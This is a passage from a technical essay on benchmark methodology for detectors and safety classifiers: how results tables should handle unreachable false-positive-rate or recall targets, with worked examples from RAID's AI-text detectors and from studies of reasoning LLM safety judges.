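| Top three merged | 20% | 90% |
| Top four merged | 50% | 95% |

Each merger discards information. An operator of the original judge could reproduce any of the other versions by lowering the threshold, so none of them can do anything that the original cannot. Under a fallback rule, however, the judge ranks higher after every merger. A rival that actually achieves 45% recall at a 1% FPR ranks below all four versions.

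A yes-or-no system that raises many false alarms gets the advantage even if its developer isn't trying to game the benchmark, because its only usable operating point is reported as its result whatever the target was.

A recall target creates the same problem in reverse. Under "FPR at 95% recall", the correct figure for the five-score judge is 50%. A yes-or-no system with 47% recall and an 11% false positive rate, the rates of the best Anthropic model in Shefa and colleagues' study, would be listed at 11%. It would look more than four times better only because it misses more than half of the cases it should catch.

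### Whether printing the actual FPR is enough

The obvious fix is to print the FPR that the fallback threshold produced, so that the cell reads "60% (at 4% FPR)". The entry is then accurate, and sometimes a reader needs nothing more. On recipes, for example, ZeroGPT has 63.7% recall at a 52% FPR and GPTZero has 67.6% recall at a 5% FPR, so GPTZero is better on both measures.

On Wikipedia, ZeroGPT caught 7.8 percentage points more of the machine-written articles than GPTZero did, but it wrongly flagged nearly half of the human-written ones. Most people would choose GPTZero, but that choice depends on how bad they think a false alarm is. The evaluator fixed the false positive rate (FPR) so that readers would not have to make that judgement for every pair of systems.

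The extra figure is also lost when someone sorts or averages the results. Dugan and colleagues printed ZeroGPT's actual rates in an appendix, but in their overall results its average recall of 65.5% sits between GLTR's 62.6% and GPTZero's 66.5%. Only an asterisk marks it as coming from a different test. A reader who knows about the overrun still cannot correct the average for it.

The actual FPR also doesn't show whether the detector could have reached a lower one. Readers could take the 9% for books as ZeroGPT's limit, because only a separate table shows that it could reach 1% at a threshold of 1.000. An evaluator who uses fallbacks should therefore also report the lowest usable FPR.

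Counts would help too, because a reported FPR can be wrong. Dugan and colleagues list an FPR of 0.90% for ZeroGPT at a threshold of 0.95 in one table and 16.9% at a threshold of 1.000 in another. Raising a threshold cannot increase the FPR, so the two figures cannot both be correct for the same texts. They probably use different denominators. If ZeroGPT scored 100 human texts in each domain, the rates at 1.000 add up to 135 false alarms in 800 texts, or 16.9%. Dividing the same 135 by all 14,971 human texts in the benchmark gives 0.90%.

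If that is right, the lower figure is wrong, and so is the paper's claim that no commercial detector exceeded 1.7% at common thresholds. ZeroGPT's 1.71% at a threshold of 0.25 would correspond to about 256 false alarms in 800 texts, or 32%. An entry of "135 of 800" would have let readers catch the discrepancy.

A better solution is to compare all the detectors at an FPR limit that the coarsest one can meet. If the five-score judge cannot go below 4%, the evaluator can add a column with every system's best recall at an FPR of 4% or less. The judge's 60% recall can then be compared directly with the other systems' figures. Readers can make such comparisons by eye using Dugan and colleagues' graph of recall against FPR for all twelve detectors. However, each coarse detector may need its own column, and a column at 48% for ZeroGPT on Wikipedia would not be useful to anyone who wants to use a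 detector.

Reporting the actual FPR is enough for a reader checking whether one detector meets their needs. It is enough for ranking detectors only if the amounts by which they exceed the target FPR are small compared with the differences in their recall.

### Flagging a random share of tied cases

An operator can reach a 1% FPR with the five-score judge by treating prompts with the same score differently. Flagging each prompt with the top score with probability 1/4 lowers the expected FPR from 4% to 1% and the expected recall from 60% to 15%.

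The general method mixes two neighbouring thresholds. Let the stricter one have FPR f₁ and recall r₁, and the looser one f₂ and r₂, with the target α between f₁ and f₂. For each input, the operator uses the looser threshold with probability

λ = (α − f₁) / (f₂ − f₁)

and the stricter one otherwise. The expected FPR is then exactly α, and the expected recall is

r₁ + λ(r₂ − r₁).

For the judge at 1%, the stricter rule flags nothing, so f₁ and r₁ are both 0 and λ is 1/4. At a 5% target, the neighbours are the operating points at 4% and 10%, so λ is 1/6 and the expected recall is 63.3%, compared with 60% from the best single threshold within the limit. Scott, Niranjan and Prager described this way of combining classifiers in 1998, and Provost and Fawcett used it in 2001 in their work on choosing classifiers when the costs of errors are uncertain.

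Scoring this way removes the reward for exceeding the target FPR. At a 1% FPR, the four versions of the judge in the table above have expected recalls of 15%, 8%, 4.5% and 1.9%, so every merger now lowers the judge's recall. To bring ZeroGPT's FPR on Wikipedia from 48% to 5%, an operator would flag about one in ten of the articles with the top score, and recall would fall from 70.6% to 7.4%. Recall would fall to 12.4% on news and 6.1% on recipes.

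The method meets the target only on average. A single pass over the judge's test set could flag anywhere from zero to four benign prompts. There is a 26% chance that it flags two or more, which puts the FPR for that pass above the limit.

The more serious objection is that people with identical scores get different treatment. In RAID's setting, flagging a text can amount to an accusation. A teacher could hardly justify accusing, at random, one in ten of the students whose essays received the same score. Dugan and colleagues oppose any disciplinary use of these detectors, and a lottery would make such use worse.

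Randomising also weakens a detector against anyone who can retry. A harmful prompt with the judge's top score has a 75% chance of getting through on one attempt and a 94% chance of getting through at least once in two attempts. The operator could make the draw depend on the prompt's text, so that exact repeats get the same result, but changing a word would produce a new draw.

These objections are weaker when a flag only sends a conversation to a human reviewer. A team that can read only a quarter of the top-scoring conversations can reasonably pick that quarter at random, and the 15% then describes what the team will catch. Even if nobody plans to select conversations at random, the figure is still useful for comparing detectors at the same FPR, provided the evaluator labels it as randomised.

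### Interpolating between thresholds

Many programs get the same 15% by interpolating instead of randomising. They draw a straight line between the operating point that flags nothing and the one at 4% FPR and 60% recall, and read off the recall at 1% FPR. The arithmetic is the same as for randomising, but no threshold on the judge gives 15% recall at 1% FPR.

Interpolation can also distort results when the threshold is fixed and there is no target, as it did in the 21 published results that Xiao recomputed in November 2026. The original code looked up the error rates at a threshold of 0.5. If no input had exactly that score, the code interpolated linearly between the rates at the neighbouring scores.

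The error was largest for a classifier that made a single yes-or-no split on BLEU, a measure of word overlap between two texts. It gave only two scores, one above 0.5 and one below. With the threshold at the upper score, it flagged 23 of 1,500 benign texts, or 1.5%. With the threshold at the lower score, it flagged everything. Because 0.5 lay about halfway between the two scores, the straight line between these two rates gave an FPR of 50.0%.

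The classifier that combined three measures of overlap, and so produced many more scores, had a published FPR of 2.2%, while the direct count gave 1.9%. The single-split classifier was almost as good on this test set, with 99.7% recall at a threshold of 0.5. Its published FPR implied about 750 false alarms in 1,500 benign texts, but it raised 23.

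## Scoring an unreachable target as total failure

An evaluator who scores unreachable targets as total failure gives the five-score judge 0% for "recall at 1% FPR". This score is accurate under that limit, because an operator could meet the limit only by flagging nothing, and would therefore catch no harmful prompts. It may still seem harsh, since the judge's strictest usable rule catches 60% of harmful prompts, though it exceeds the limit.

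Some software produces this zero without any special rule for infeasible cells. The Python function *roc_curve* in scikit-learn lists a detector's operating points, starting with an infinite threshold, where recall and FPR are both 0. A program that searches the judge's list for the highest recall at an FPR of 1% or less finds only that entry and returns its recall of 0.

A system that cannot reach a recall target is given an FPR of 100%. This corrects the ranking under "FPR at 95% recall", where a fallback threshold put a yes-or-no system with 47% recall well ahead of the judge. With the failure score, that system gets 100% and ranks behind the judge, which has 50%. The evaluator has to enter the worst value for each column, because writing zero in every failed cell would give a perfect result in an FPR column.

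### Why no system gains by failing

Scoring an unreachable target as total failure means nobody has to decide how large a miss is acceptable. It also means a system never gains by missing the target, as the merged versions of the judge show.

| Version of the judge | Recall at 1% FPR | Recall at 5% FPR | Recall at 10% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five scores | 0% | 60% | 80% |
| Top two merged | 0% | 0% | 80% |
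| Top three merged | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Top four merged | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Merging scores removes operating points without adding any, so the highest recall within a limit can only fall or stay the same. Organisers of algorithm competitions penalise unfinished runs for a similar reason.

A developer can still raise the score without improving the detector by adding random decimals to break ties. Suppose each of the 16 prompts that scored 5 gets a random decimal. A 1% limit allows one false alarm, so the evaluator can lower the threshold until just before it would flag a second benign prompt. On average, this catches 4.8 of the 12 harmful prompts, and the judge's recall rises from 0% to 24%. The decimals rank the tied prompts at random, regardless of harm, and part of the gain comes from choosing the threshold after seeing which prompts are benign.

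### What common software returns

Keras, a machine-learning library, has a metric that finds the best recall at a required precision and, according to *Classification metrics based on True/False positives & negatives*, returns 0.0 if that precision is not achievable. The judge's precision never exceeds 75%, so with a target of 80% its recall would be 0.0, although it can catch 60% of harmful prompts at 75% precision. The metric returns only this number, without a threshold. Keras uses the same code to find the best specificity (1 − FPR) at a required recall, so an unreachable recall target gives a specificity of zero, or an FPR of 100%.

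TorchMetrics, another library, returns a threshold as well. Lightning AI's *Recall At Fixed Precision* gives an example in which a model sorts four inputs into five classes and the required precision is 50%. The model gets two inputs right and confuses the other two with each other. The function treats each class in turn as the positive one and returns recalls of 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, with thresholds of 0.75 for the first two classes and 1,000,000 for the other three.

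Those three zeros have two causes. For each of the two confused classes, a threshold of 0.75 flags only the wrong input, with a precision of 0%, and a threshold of 0.05 flags all four inputs, with a precision of 25%, so the target is unreachable. The fifth class has no positive cases, so its recall is undefined. The function returns the same pair of numbers in both situations.

The average of the five recalls is 40%. Without the class that has no cases, it is 50%, and without all three zeros it is 100%. An evaluator can defend counting the two confused classes as failures, but the empty class should not lower the model's average because it provides no evidence about the model.

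Anyone who looks at the threshold of 1,000,000 can see that the search failed, but the library's plotting function shows only the recall by default, and a program may pass the threshold on without checking it. Scores here lie between 0 and 1, so a monitor deployed with that threshold would never flag anything, and its operator might conclude that the traffic is harmless. Averaging thresholds across test splits can cause the same problem. If nine splits give a threshold of 0.9 and a tenth gives 1,000,000, the mean is about 100,001, which no score can reach.

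Other libraries behave differently:

- *metric_constrain*, a function in the R package cutpointr, sets the metric to zero at every threshold that breaks the constraint. If no usable threshold meets an FPR limit, flagging nothing ties at zero with all the thresholds that exceed the limit. A program that picks the maximum could then deploy any of them.
- TorchEval fills in the best value for recall when a class has no positive cases. PyTorch's *Source code for torcheval.metrics.functional.classification.precision_recall_curve* sets recall to 1.0 at every threshold for such a class.
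- scikit-learn's *sklearn.metrics.precision_recall_fscore_support* lets the user replace an undefined rate with 0, 1 or "not a number", and it leaves the last of these out of averages. The default is 0 with a warning.

A zero can also come from testing too few thresholds. Keras tries 200 evenly spaced thresholds by default, about 0.005 apart, so it may find none that meets the false-alarm limit for a detector that scores most inputs above 0.995. Lightning AI's *Sensitivity At Specificity* has a milder example with one benign and three harmful inputs, where recall within the false-alarm limit is 100% if every distinct score is used as a threshold but 67% with five preset thresholds.

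### Zeros from models that reason first

*Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025), a study from Apple, contains many zeros of this sort. It tested whether language models are better detectors if they reason before they answer. The two tasks were recognising unsafe prompts and responses, and recognising answers that their source documents do not support. Some models were trained for the task, and others were only given instructions.

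Each model ran in two modes, classifying the text at once with reasoning off and after writing out its reasoning with reasoning on. In the safety task, the score in both modes was the probability the model gave to "Unsafe" rather than "Safe". Chegini and colleagues then tightened the threshold until the FPR was within a limit, and recorded the recall.

Reasoning raised the average accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained to classify safety from 76.9% to 80.6%. But at a 1% false positive rate, recall fell from 40.0% without reasoning to 13.8% with it.

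Chegini and colleagues attribute the loss to polarised scores. Without reasoning, the model gave many texts moderate scores, between 0.3 and 0.7, including texts that it misjudged. With reasoning, most scores were below 0.1 or above 0.9, and the mistakes were as extreme as the correct answers. In one example, the model's estimate of the probability that a harmless text was unsafe rose from 9% to 99% as it reasoned. A strict FPR limit puts the threshold above nearly all the benign scores. If some of those are 0.99, the threshold also excludes most of the harmful texts.

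Reasoning does not always have this effect. On CovidQA, one of the datasets for unsupported answers, the model QwQ-32B raised few false alarms when it reasoned (an FPR of 2.4% at the default threshold), and reasoning increased its recall at a 1% FPR from 26.6% to 70.6%.

The trained Llama model's zeros are on HarmBench and XSTest, two sets of chatbot responses. The table gives its recall within four FPR limits, with averages over all nine safety datasets for comparison.

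| Dataset | Reasoning | FPR ≤ 0.1% | FPR ≤ 1% | FPR ≤ 3% | FPR ≤ 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | on | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| HarmBench | off | 9.5% | 21.2% | 38.5% | 52.7% |
| XSTest | on | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.3% | 2.6% |
| XSTest | off | 55.1% | 78.2% | 88.5% | 89.7% |
| Average of nine | on | 3.7% | 13.8% | 32.2% | 46.0% |
| Average of nine | off | 19.8% | 40.0% | 54.8% | 62.6% |

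### What the zeros hide

Critics of failure scores can object that a zero does not distinguish a detector with no usable threshold from one whose usable threshold catches almost nothing. The published XSTest result at 1% is consistent with either explanation. The published percentages fit a test set of 368 benign and 78 harmful responses, so the limit allows three false alarms. Four or more benign responses may share the top score, so that no usable threshold meets the limit, or one to three may score higher than every harmful response, so that a usable threshold exists but catches nothing.

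This hardly matters to an operator with a strict limit, because even at the 5% limit, which allows 18 false alarms, the detector catches only two of the 78 harmful responses. The HarmBench results are just as poor. The five-score judge would also score 0% recall at the 1% and 3% limits, but 60% at 5%. Reporting recall at several limits therefore distinguishes a near miss from a detector that fails across the whole strict range, even if every unreachable target gets a zero.

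The zeros don't show how the Llama model performs at looser limits. At its default threshold, with reasoning on, it catches 97.4% of the harmful XSTest responses at an FPR of 17.9%. Someone who only needs to sort responses for a second check might accept that rate. On HarmBench, the default threshold gives 89.0% recall at an FPR of 44.1%, which few operators would want.

Chegini and colleagues found more zeros when they asked QwQ-32B to state its confidence from 0 to 100 and used that number as the score. Recall at a 1% FPR was then 0.0% on five of the nine safety datasets without reasoning and on four with reasoning. The table compares the stated numbers with the token probabilities (the model's probabilities for its possible answers), which came from identical prompts.

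| Score from QwQ-32B | Reasoning | XSTest | Average of nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | off | 94.9% | 30.6% |
| Token probability | on | 73.1% | 16.8% |
| Stated confidence | off | 0.0% | 10.0% |
| Stated confidence | on | 42.3% | 15.5% |

Without reasoning, the model ranked nearly all the harmful XSTest responses above nearly all the benign ones, yet its stated confidence gave a recall of zero, probably because of ties. Chegini and colleagues suggest that stated confidence takes values too far apart for the threshold to hit a particular false positive rate. On XSTest, four benign responses with the top value would be enough to make a 1% limit unreachable.

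A reader who judged the model by this 0.0% would reject a good detector because of its scoring method. Using the token probabilities instead recovers almost all of the lost recall. That would not help the Llama model, whose zeros already come from token probabilities. Turning its reasoning off does help, and averaging its scores with reasoning on and off might too. When Chegini and colleagues averaged QwQ-32B's scores this way, its recall on CovidQA at a 1% FPR rose to 79.2%, higher than in either mode alone.

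### How much a zero understates a detector

Scoring an unreachable target as total failure makes the score change abruptly with the target. The five-score judge has 60% recall at a 4% limit but is scored 0% at 3.9%, although no operator would notice the difference between those limits. If an evaluator happens to pick a round number just below a detector's lowest usable FPR, the detector is scored 0%.

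The expected recall from randomising among tied inputs measures how much recall a score of zero leaves out. For the judge, this is 15% at a 1% limit and 58.5% at a 3.9% limit, so the zero is badly misleading at the higher limit.

On Wikipedia articles, ZeroGPT missed its 5% limit by 43 points. Its randomised recall there is 7.4%, so a failure score of 0% is much closer than the published 70.6%. Failure scores are therefore fairly accurate for detectors that miss the limit by a wide margin, but too low for detectors that narrowly miss it and have high recall.

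### When the zero is true and when it is a penalty

A failure score is literally correct for a limit on FPR alone or a target for recall alone, because it is the result of flagging nothing or flagging everything, respectively. The exception is a recall target above the ceiling set by an earlier filter. No threshold reaches that recall, even at an FPR of 100%, so reporting an FPR of 100% is a penalty.

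With a precision target, the zero is always a penalty, because flagging nothing has no defined precision and so does not meet the target. Some software hides this by convention. scikit-learn's *precision_recall_curve* ends its results with a precision of 1 and a recall of 0, a point with no corresponding threshold, added so that the graph starts on the vertical axis. A program that searches the results for the best recall at 80% precision will return 0 for the judge because of this added point.

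Joint targets have the same problem, because a detector that flags nothing fails the recall requirement. A zero in such a cell records that the detector failed, not the performance of a rule that an operator could run.

A zero assigned as a penalty is easier to recognise than a true zero. Any threshold with a precision above zero catches at least one harmful input, so its recall is also above zero. If the test set contains harmful cases and the threshold search was thorough, zero recall at a precision target must mean the target was unreachable. Zero recall at an FPR limit can be ambiguous, as it is on XSTest.

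## Averaging only the results that reach the target

An evaluator can also leave a cell empty when the system cannot reach the target, and average the remaining cells. The five-score judge then has no entry under "recall at 1% FPR" for datasets on which it cannot meet the limit, and its average covers only the other datasets. RAID's leaderboard has stored empty values for missed targets since July 2025.

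The main argument for this feasible-only average is that every result in it was measured and meets the limit in the column heading. Omitting the other results avoids both a fallback threshold, which would put looser results under a stricter heading, and a failure score, which would record 0% for a judge that catches 60% of harmful prompts.

An average that includes zeros can also be hard to interpret. Suppose a detector has 90% recall on four datasets and cannot meet the limit on six others. If those six count as zeros, its average recall is 36%, which is far from its result on any of the ten. An operator whose traffic resembles the first four datasets can expect about 90% recall.

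The evaluator has to leave a cell out of the average when its rate is undefined, as Xiao's recall is for agents that resisted every attack.

The trouble is that each system's average may then cover different datasets, and the missing ones are those on which the system failed.

### Leaving out a cell, a dataset or a system

If the evaluator drops a single cell, only one system's average changes, but readers can no longer compare that system with the others on the same data. Dropping the dataset for every system restores the comparison but discards valid results from the systems that met the target. Dropping the system keeps the other systems' results intact but leaves readers without any results for the dropped one.

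Aderinola, D'Ascanio and colleagues (2025), in *costream*, compared five classifiers that detect falls from a motion sensor worn on the lower back. For each, they chose the threshold that minimised a weighted sum of false alarms and missed falls. One classifier, MiniRocket, returned only yes-or-no decisions, so changing the threshold had no effect on it. They left it out of the table of chosen thresholds, explained why in the caption, and reported its one operating point, 73.4% recall at 1.00 false alarms per hour, in the text.

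By that figure, MiniRocket does better at a similar false alarm rate than two of the four classifiers in the table. Catch22 has 67.5% recall at 1.06 false alarms per hour, and ResNet has 61.3% at 1.11. Someone who saw only the table might choose one of those two without knowing that MiniRocket was better.

### How far omission moves an average

Let p be the feasibility rate, which is the share of cells in which a system reached the target. Let m be its average over those cells, and v the average value that the evaluator would otherwise enter in the rest. The average over all cells is then

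pm + (1 − p)v,

and leaving out the infeasible cells changes it by

m − [pm + (1 − p)v] = (1 − p)(m − v).

Leaving out the missing cells changes the average a lot if there are many of them and the system would have done much worse in them than in the others. Under an FPR limit, a cell that misses the target gets a failure score of 0, so the average over only the feasible cells equals the full average divided by the fraction of cells that are feasible. When lower numbers are better, as with FPR at 95% recall, leaving out the missing cells lowers the average, which also makes the system look better.

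For example, suppose system A reaches the target on 4 of 10 datasets, with an average recall of 0.90, and system B reaches it on all 10, with an average of 0.80. A leads on the feasible-only average. If each failure is scored as zero, A's average falls to 0.4 × 0.90 = 0.36, and B leads. An evaluator who thinks zero is too harsh would still have to credit A with an average recall of 0.73 on the six datasets where it could not reach the target to bring it level with B.

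The formula also weakens the claim that omitting cells avoids invented numbers. If v equals m, the full average is also m, so leaving cells out gives the same average as filling them with the system's own average from the cells where it reached the target. For A, this amounts to assuming 0.90 recall on six datasets where it has no usable threshold.

*Reliable Benchmarking of Artifact Detection in Computational Pathology* (2026) reports a shift of this kind in a benchmark for finding flaws in microscope images of tissue. A rule that restricts scoring to tissue removes 41.4% of the annotation for out-of-focus areas, and misses there do not count as errors. The same predictions have a sensitivity of 0.892 on the remaining 58.6% and 0.527 on the full annotation. By the formula, sensitivity in the excluded part must have been about 0.01. The rule removes only 2.6% of the annotation for air bubbles,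 so it makes the detection of out-of-focus areas look much better relative to that of air bubbles.

More test data does not remove the shift, because the formula does not depend on sample size. By contrast, *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) shows that the winner's curse, the tendency of a top-ranked score to include some luck, shrinks as the number of tasks grows. The paper estimates that luck adds 0.9 percentage points to the leading score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software engineering tasks.

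### An average that rises as every result gets worse

Omission can also reverse a trend. The table gives a hypothetical detector's recall on three datasets as the evaluator tightens the FPR limit.

| FPR limit | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 | Dataset 3 | Feasible-only average | Average with zeros |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 1% | 0.8 | 0.4 | unreachable | 0.60 | 0.40 |
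| 0.1% | 0.7 | unreachable | unreachable | 0.70 | 0.23 |

Each time the limit tightens, every dataset where the detector could still reach the target either has lower recall or no longer allows the detector to reach it. Yet the feasible-only average stays at 0.60 and then rises to 0.70, because removing a below-average cell raises the average, and here the weakest cells drop out first. A reader who saw only the feasible-only column would conclude that the detector works best under the strictest limit.

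Developers can exploit an average that leaves out unreachable targets. Suppose a judge has 90% recall at a 5% FPR limit on an easy dataset and 60% on a hard one, for an average of 75%. The developer then merges the judge's top two scores, which makes the limit unreachable on the hard dataset and changes nothing on the easy one. The average rises to 90%, although merging the scores only removed information. If the unreachable result counted as 0% recall, the average would fall to 45%.

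### Two published averages, recalculated

ZeroGPT could not meet RAID's 5% limit in three domains (news, Wikipedia and recipes), and its published average includes fallback results for them. Dugan and colleagues published only the first average in the table below. The other three come from applying a different rule to their domain results.

| Treatment of the three domains | ZeroGPT's average recall | Rank among 12 detectors |
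|---|---|---|
| Fallback thresholds, as published | 65.5% | 7th |
| Left out | 63.5% | 7th |
| Randomised to a 5% FPR | 42.9% | 11th |
| Scored as zero | 39.7% | 11th |

The ranks compare ZeroGPT's averages with averages over all eight domains for the other detectors. All four of ZeroGPT's averages are slightly too high because they include its 73.3% recall on books, which was measured at a 9% FPR even though ZeroGPT could have met the FPR limit there.

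Leaving out the three domains barely changes ZeroGPT's average. Its fallback thresholds flagged 29% to 52% of human texts in those domains, so its recall there averaged 68.8%, slightly above its recall elsewhere. Leaving them out removes those inflated figures but keeps ZeroGPT in seventh place, as if it could catch 63.5% of machine-written news articles within the limit. With randomised flags, it would catch 12.4% of them.

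The second case is the Llama model that Chegini and colleagues trained to classify safety. With reasoning on, its published weighted average recall at a 1% FPR is 13.8%. The unweighted average across the nine datasets is 12.1%, and it rises to 15.5% if HarmBench and XSTest, which both have a recall of zero, are left out.

Leaving out the zeros also understates how much average recall falls under a stricter limit. At a 3% FPR, HarmBench and XSTest have recall just above zero, so all nine datasets count and the plain average is 29.0%. Tightening the limit to 1% lowers the average by about 17 points if the two zeros are included, but only about 13 if they are left out.

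An evaluator could justify leaving out the two zeros only if both cells were infeasible, which the published XSTest result does not settle.

### Why unreachable cells are not a random sample

*Inference and Missing Data* (Rubin, 1976) sets out conditions under which an analyst can ignore the process that made values go missing. The simplest condition is that data are missing completely at random, which means that every case has the same probability of being missing (*Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR*). If a disk failure destroyed a random third of a results table, the average of the remaining results would still be an unbiased estimate of the full average.

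A weaker condition, called missing at random, lets the probability that a value is missing depend on things the analyst has recorded, such as the size of the dataset. The analyst can then correct for those differences. If the probability depends on the missing values themselves, the data are missing not at random, and the analyst cannot tell from the surviving values how biased they are.

Infeasible cells belong in the last group, because they are missing as a result of poor performance. When benign and harmful scores overlap so much that a system cannot meet a strict FPR limit, the overlap also lowers its recall.

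Economists face a similar problem with wages, which they can observe only for people who have jobs. People who would earn little are less likely to take a job, so the average observed wage overstates what the whole population would earn. *Sample Selection Bias as a Specification Error* (Heckman, 1977) treats this bias as the kind that arises when a model omits a relevant variable. It proposes a two-stage correction that first models who enters the sample and then adjusts the estimate. In practice, the correction works best if some factor affects entry into the sample but not the outcome. Such a factor is hard to find for a results table, because tied scores affect both whether a target is reachable and how much recall the detector has.

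An infeasible cell also differs from a missing wage. A person who did not take a job would have earned some wage that nobody observed. For an infeasible cell, the evaluator has run the detector and knows that no usable threshold meets the limit. A statistical correction would estimate what the detector might achieve with finer scores, which does not help an operator who has to use the scores the detector gives now.

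Another common correction gives extra weight to observed cases that resemble the missing ones. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) tests it in a simulation of heart patients whom doctors select for further testing. Patients whose electrocardiogram (ECG) looked safe tended to be tested only if something else suggested danger, so a safe-looking ECG became misleadingly associated with disease among tested patients. Under the most selective testing, the model ranked patients worse than chance once about 35% to 40% of positive cases came from a component the ECG could not reveal. Weights based on the ECG alone did not prevent this, but weights based on the true probability of being tested, which used information the model lacked, did.

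Infeasible cells are even harder to correct for, because they can never enter the average. *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?* (Li, 2026) makes this point about benchmarks whose construction rules exclude part of the population they are meant to represent. A fixed rule always excludes those cases, so reweighting the remaining ones cannot recover them.

### Comparing systems only on shared datasets

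To compare systems on equal terms, an evaluator can average only over the datasets on which every system reached the target. For systems A and B, these are the four datasets where A succeeded. If B's average recall on those four is 0.95, it is higher than A's 0.90, and A's apparent advantage came entirely from averaging over easier datasets.

If B has 0.88 on the four shared datasets, A leads by 0.02. Li gives a test of how fragile such a lead is. If a system leads by d on the shared data and a share w of the data is excluded, the overall ranking reverses when its lead on the excluded part is lower by more than

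d / w.

For A, this is 0.02 / 0.6, or about 0.033. A leads by 0.02 on the shared datasets, but B would win overall if A trailed by more than 0.013 on the other six.

Li applied the test to WN18RR, a benchmark in which models predict missing links between word meanings. It excludes an average of 63% of the possible answers to each question. On the answers it keeps, the model DistMult led ConvE, another model, by 0.0057 in AUROC, so a change of more than 0.0090 would reverse the order. The measured change was 0.0253, and ConvE led by 0.0104 on the full set.

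Such reversals may be uncommon. This was the only one among 15 pairs of models, and it disappeared when Li reweighted the excluded meanings so that their link counts resembled those of the kept ones. But Li's answers were excluded because of how the benchmark was built, not because a model did badly on them, so the result is weak evidence of how often infeasible cells would reverse a ranking.

In RAID, a shared-dataset comparison would unfairly penalise some detectors. Removing news, Wikipedia and recipes for all twelve detectors leaves five domains. The table shows plain averages of the published domain results for the six detectors around ZeroGPT's position. ZeroGPT's eight-domain average includes its fallback results.

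| Detector | Eight domains | Rank | Five shared domains | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastDetectGPT | 73.8% | 3rd | 72.9% | 4th |
| Winston | 71.0% | 4th | 74.3% | 3rd |
| RADAR | 67.9% | 5th | 58.0% | 8th |
| GPTZero | 66.5% | 6th | 68.7% | 5th |
| ZeroGPT | 65.5% | 7th | 63.5% | 6th |
| GLTR | 62.8% | 8th | 60.8% | 7th |

RADAR loses its two best domains, recipes (88.5%) and news (88.0%), and falls three places. ZeroGPT overtakes it because ZeroGPT's failures exclude domains where RADAR does well. FastDetectGPT and Winston also change places, although both could meet the limit in every domain. In *Benchmarking Optimization Software with Performance Profiles*, Dolan and Moré warn of this effect in tests of optimisation software. Discarding every problem that any program failed to solve biases the results against the most robust programs.

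The method can also exclude much of the data. *Conditional Inference Trees and Forests for Feature Selection* (2026) compares methods on 22 classification datasets, but only 14 have results for every setting. The paper reports both counts and sensibly uses the smaller set as a check on the main comparison.

In larger tables, few benchmarks, if any, may have scores for every model, which leaves little basis for comparing them all. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) collects scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, but only 23.3% of the cells contain a score, so the average benchmark covers about 20 of the models.

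Comparing systems two at a time preserves more data, but the results may not form a ranking. Suppose each pair of systems shares only one dataset. If A beats B on dataset 1, B beats C on dataset 2, and C beats A on dataset 3, each system beats one rival and loses to the other.

### Bounds on the full average

Another option is to leave the missing values unspecified and report the range that the full average could take. The economist Charles Manski developed this approach for data with missing outcomes. Since recall lies between 0 and 1, the full average must lie between

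pm and pm + (1 − p).

For system A, the range is 0.36 to 0.96. B's average of 0.80 falls inside it, so we cannot rank the two systems from these bounds. The width of the range is always 1 − p, however many examples each dataset contains.

A detector's recall at its fallback threshold can narrow the range. Suppose a developer finds a way to separate the inputs that share the detector's top score. If flagging the whole group exceeds the FPR limit, any rule within the limit can flag only part of it, so recall cannot exceed that of the fallback threshold, which flags the whole group. If A's fallback recall on the six missing datasets averages 0.70, its full average is at most 0.36 + 0.6 × 0.70 = 0.78. B would then rank first however the developer broke A's ties.

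For ZeroGPT, this range is 39.7% to 65.5%, setting aside the problem with its result for books. The upper end, which is the published average, would be correct only if a finer score could place every machine-written text in the top group ahead of nearly all the human-written ones. Even then, ZeroGPT would rank no higher than seventh, and at the lower end it would rank eleventh.

Recall at a looser FPR limit can also give an upper bound on recall at a stricter one. The trained Llama model's recall at a 3% FPR is 0.4% on HarmBench and 1.3% on XSTest, so its recall at 1% cannot be higher than that. Its plain average over the nine datasets is therefore between 12.1% and 12.3%. The feasible-only average of 15.5% leaves out these two datasets and is above this range, so the published results rule it out as the average over all nine.

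### Filling the gaps from ranks

Researchers have also developed ways to rank systems when benchmark scores are missing. *Towards More Robust NLP System Evaluation* (Himmi, Irurozki and colleagues, 2023) lists high costs, private data and errors in data collection among the reasons scores are missing. It notes that evaluators often discard the affected data or ignore the missing scores when averaging.

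Their method uses ranks instead of scores:

1. For each task, it considers every complete ranking that keeps the systems with scores in their observed order, and treats all of these rankings as equally likely.
2. For each pair of systems, it calculates how often one ranks above the other.
3. It adds up these proportions over all tasks and orders the systems by their totals, a procedure known as a Borda count.

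Himmi and colleagues tested the rank-based method by randomly removing scores from benchmarks of language tasks and comparing the resulting rankings with the original. When roughly 5% to 40% of the scores were missing, the correlation with the original ranking was more than 10 points higher for the rank-based method than for an average of the remaining scores.

That test supports the method for scores that are missing by chance. The method's first step is too generous for an infeasible cell, because it places a system without a score in the middle of the ranking on average, which is position 6.5 among twelve detectors. ZeroGPT ranked 7th, 6th, 9th, 7th and 7th in the five domains where it could meet RAID's limit, an average of 7.2. Treating its scores in the other three domains as missing would improve that average to 6.9, so ZeroGPT would benefit from failing to meet the limit. Placing it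 last in those three domains gives an average of 9.0.

Himmi and colleagues' method could still be useful in a table with both kinds of gap. The evaluator would rank a system last on any dataset where it ran but could not reach the target, and use the method to fill in only the scores nobody measured.

### Printing the feasibility rate beside the average

The simplest remedy is to print p beside m, as in "0.90 (4 of 10 datasets)". Readers can then multiply the two to recover the average that includes failure scores, 0.36. In the earlier example of a tightening limit, the entries would be 0.60 (3 of 3), 0.60 (2 of 3) and 0.70 (1 of 3), and readers would not mistake the last entry for an improvement.

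The extra figure does not correct the ranking by itself. A leaderboard that sorts by m still puts A first, and the count does not show which datasets A missed. Two systems can each reach the target on five of ten datasets with no dataset in common. Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013), in *What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?*, say that inference from incomplete data should generally take account of the pattern of missing values as well as the observed values. For a results table, this means naming the datasets on which each system missed the target.

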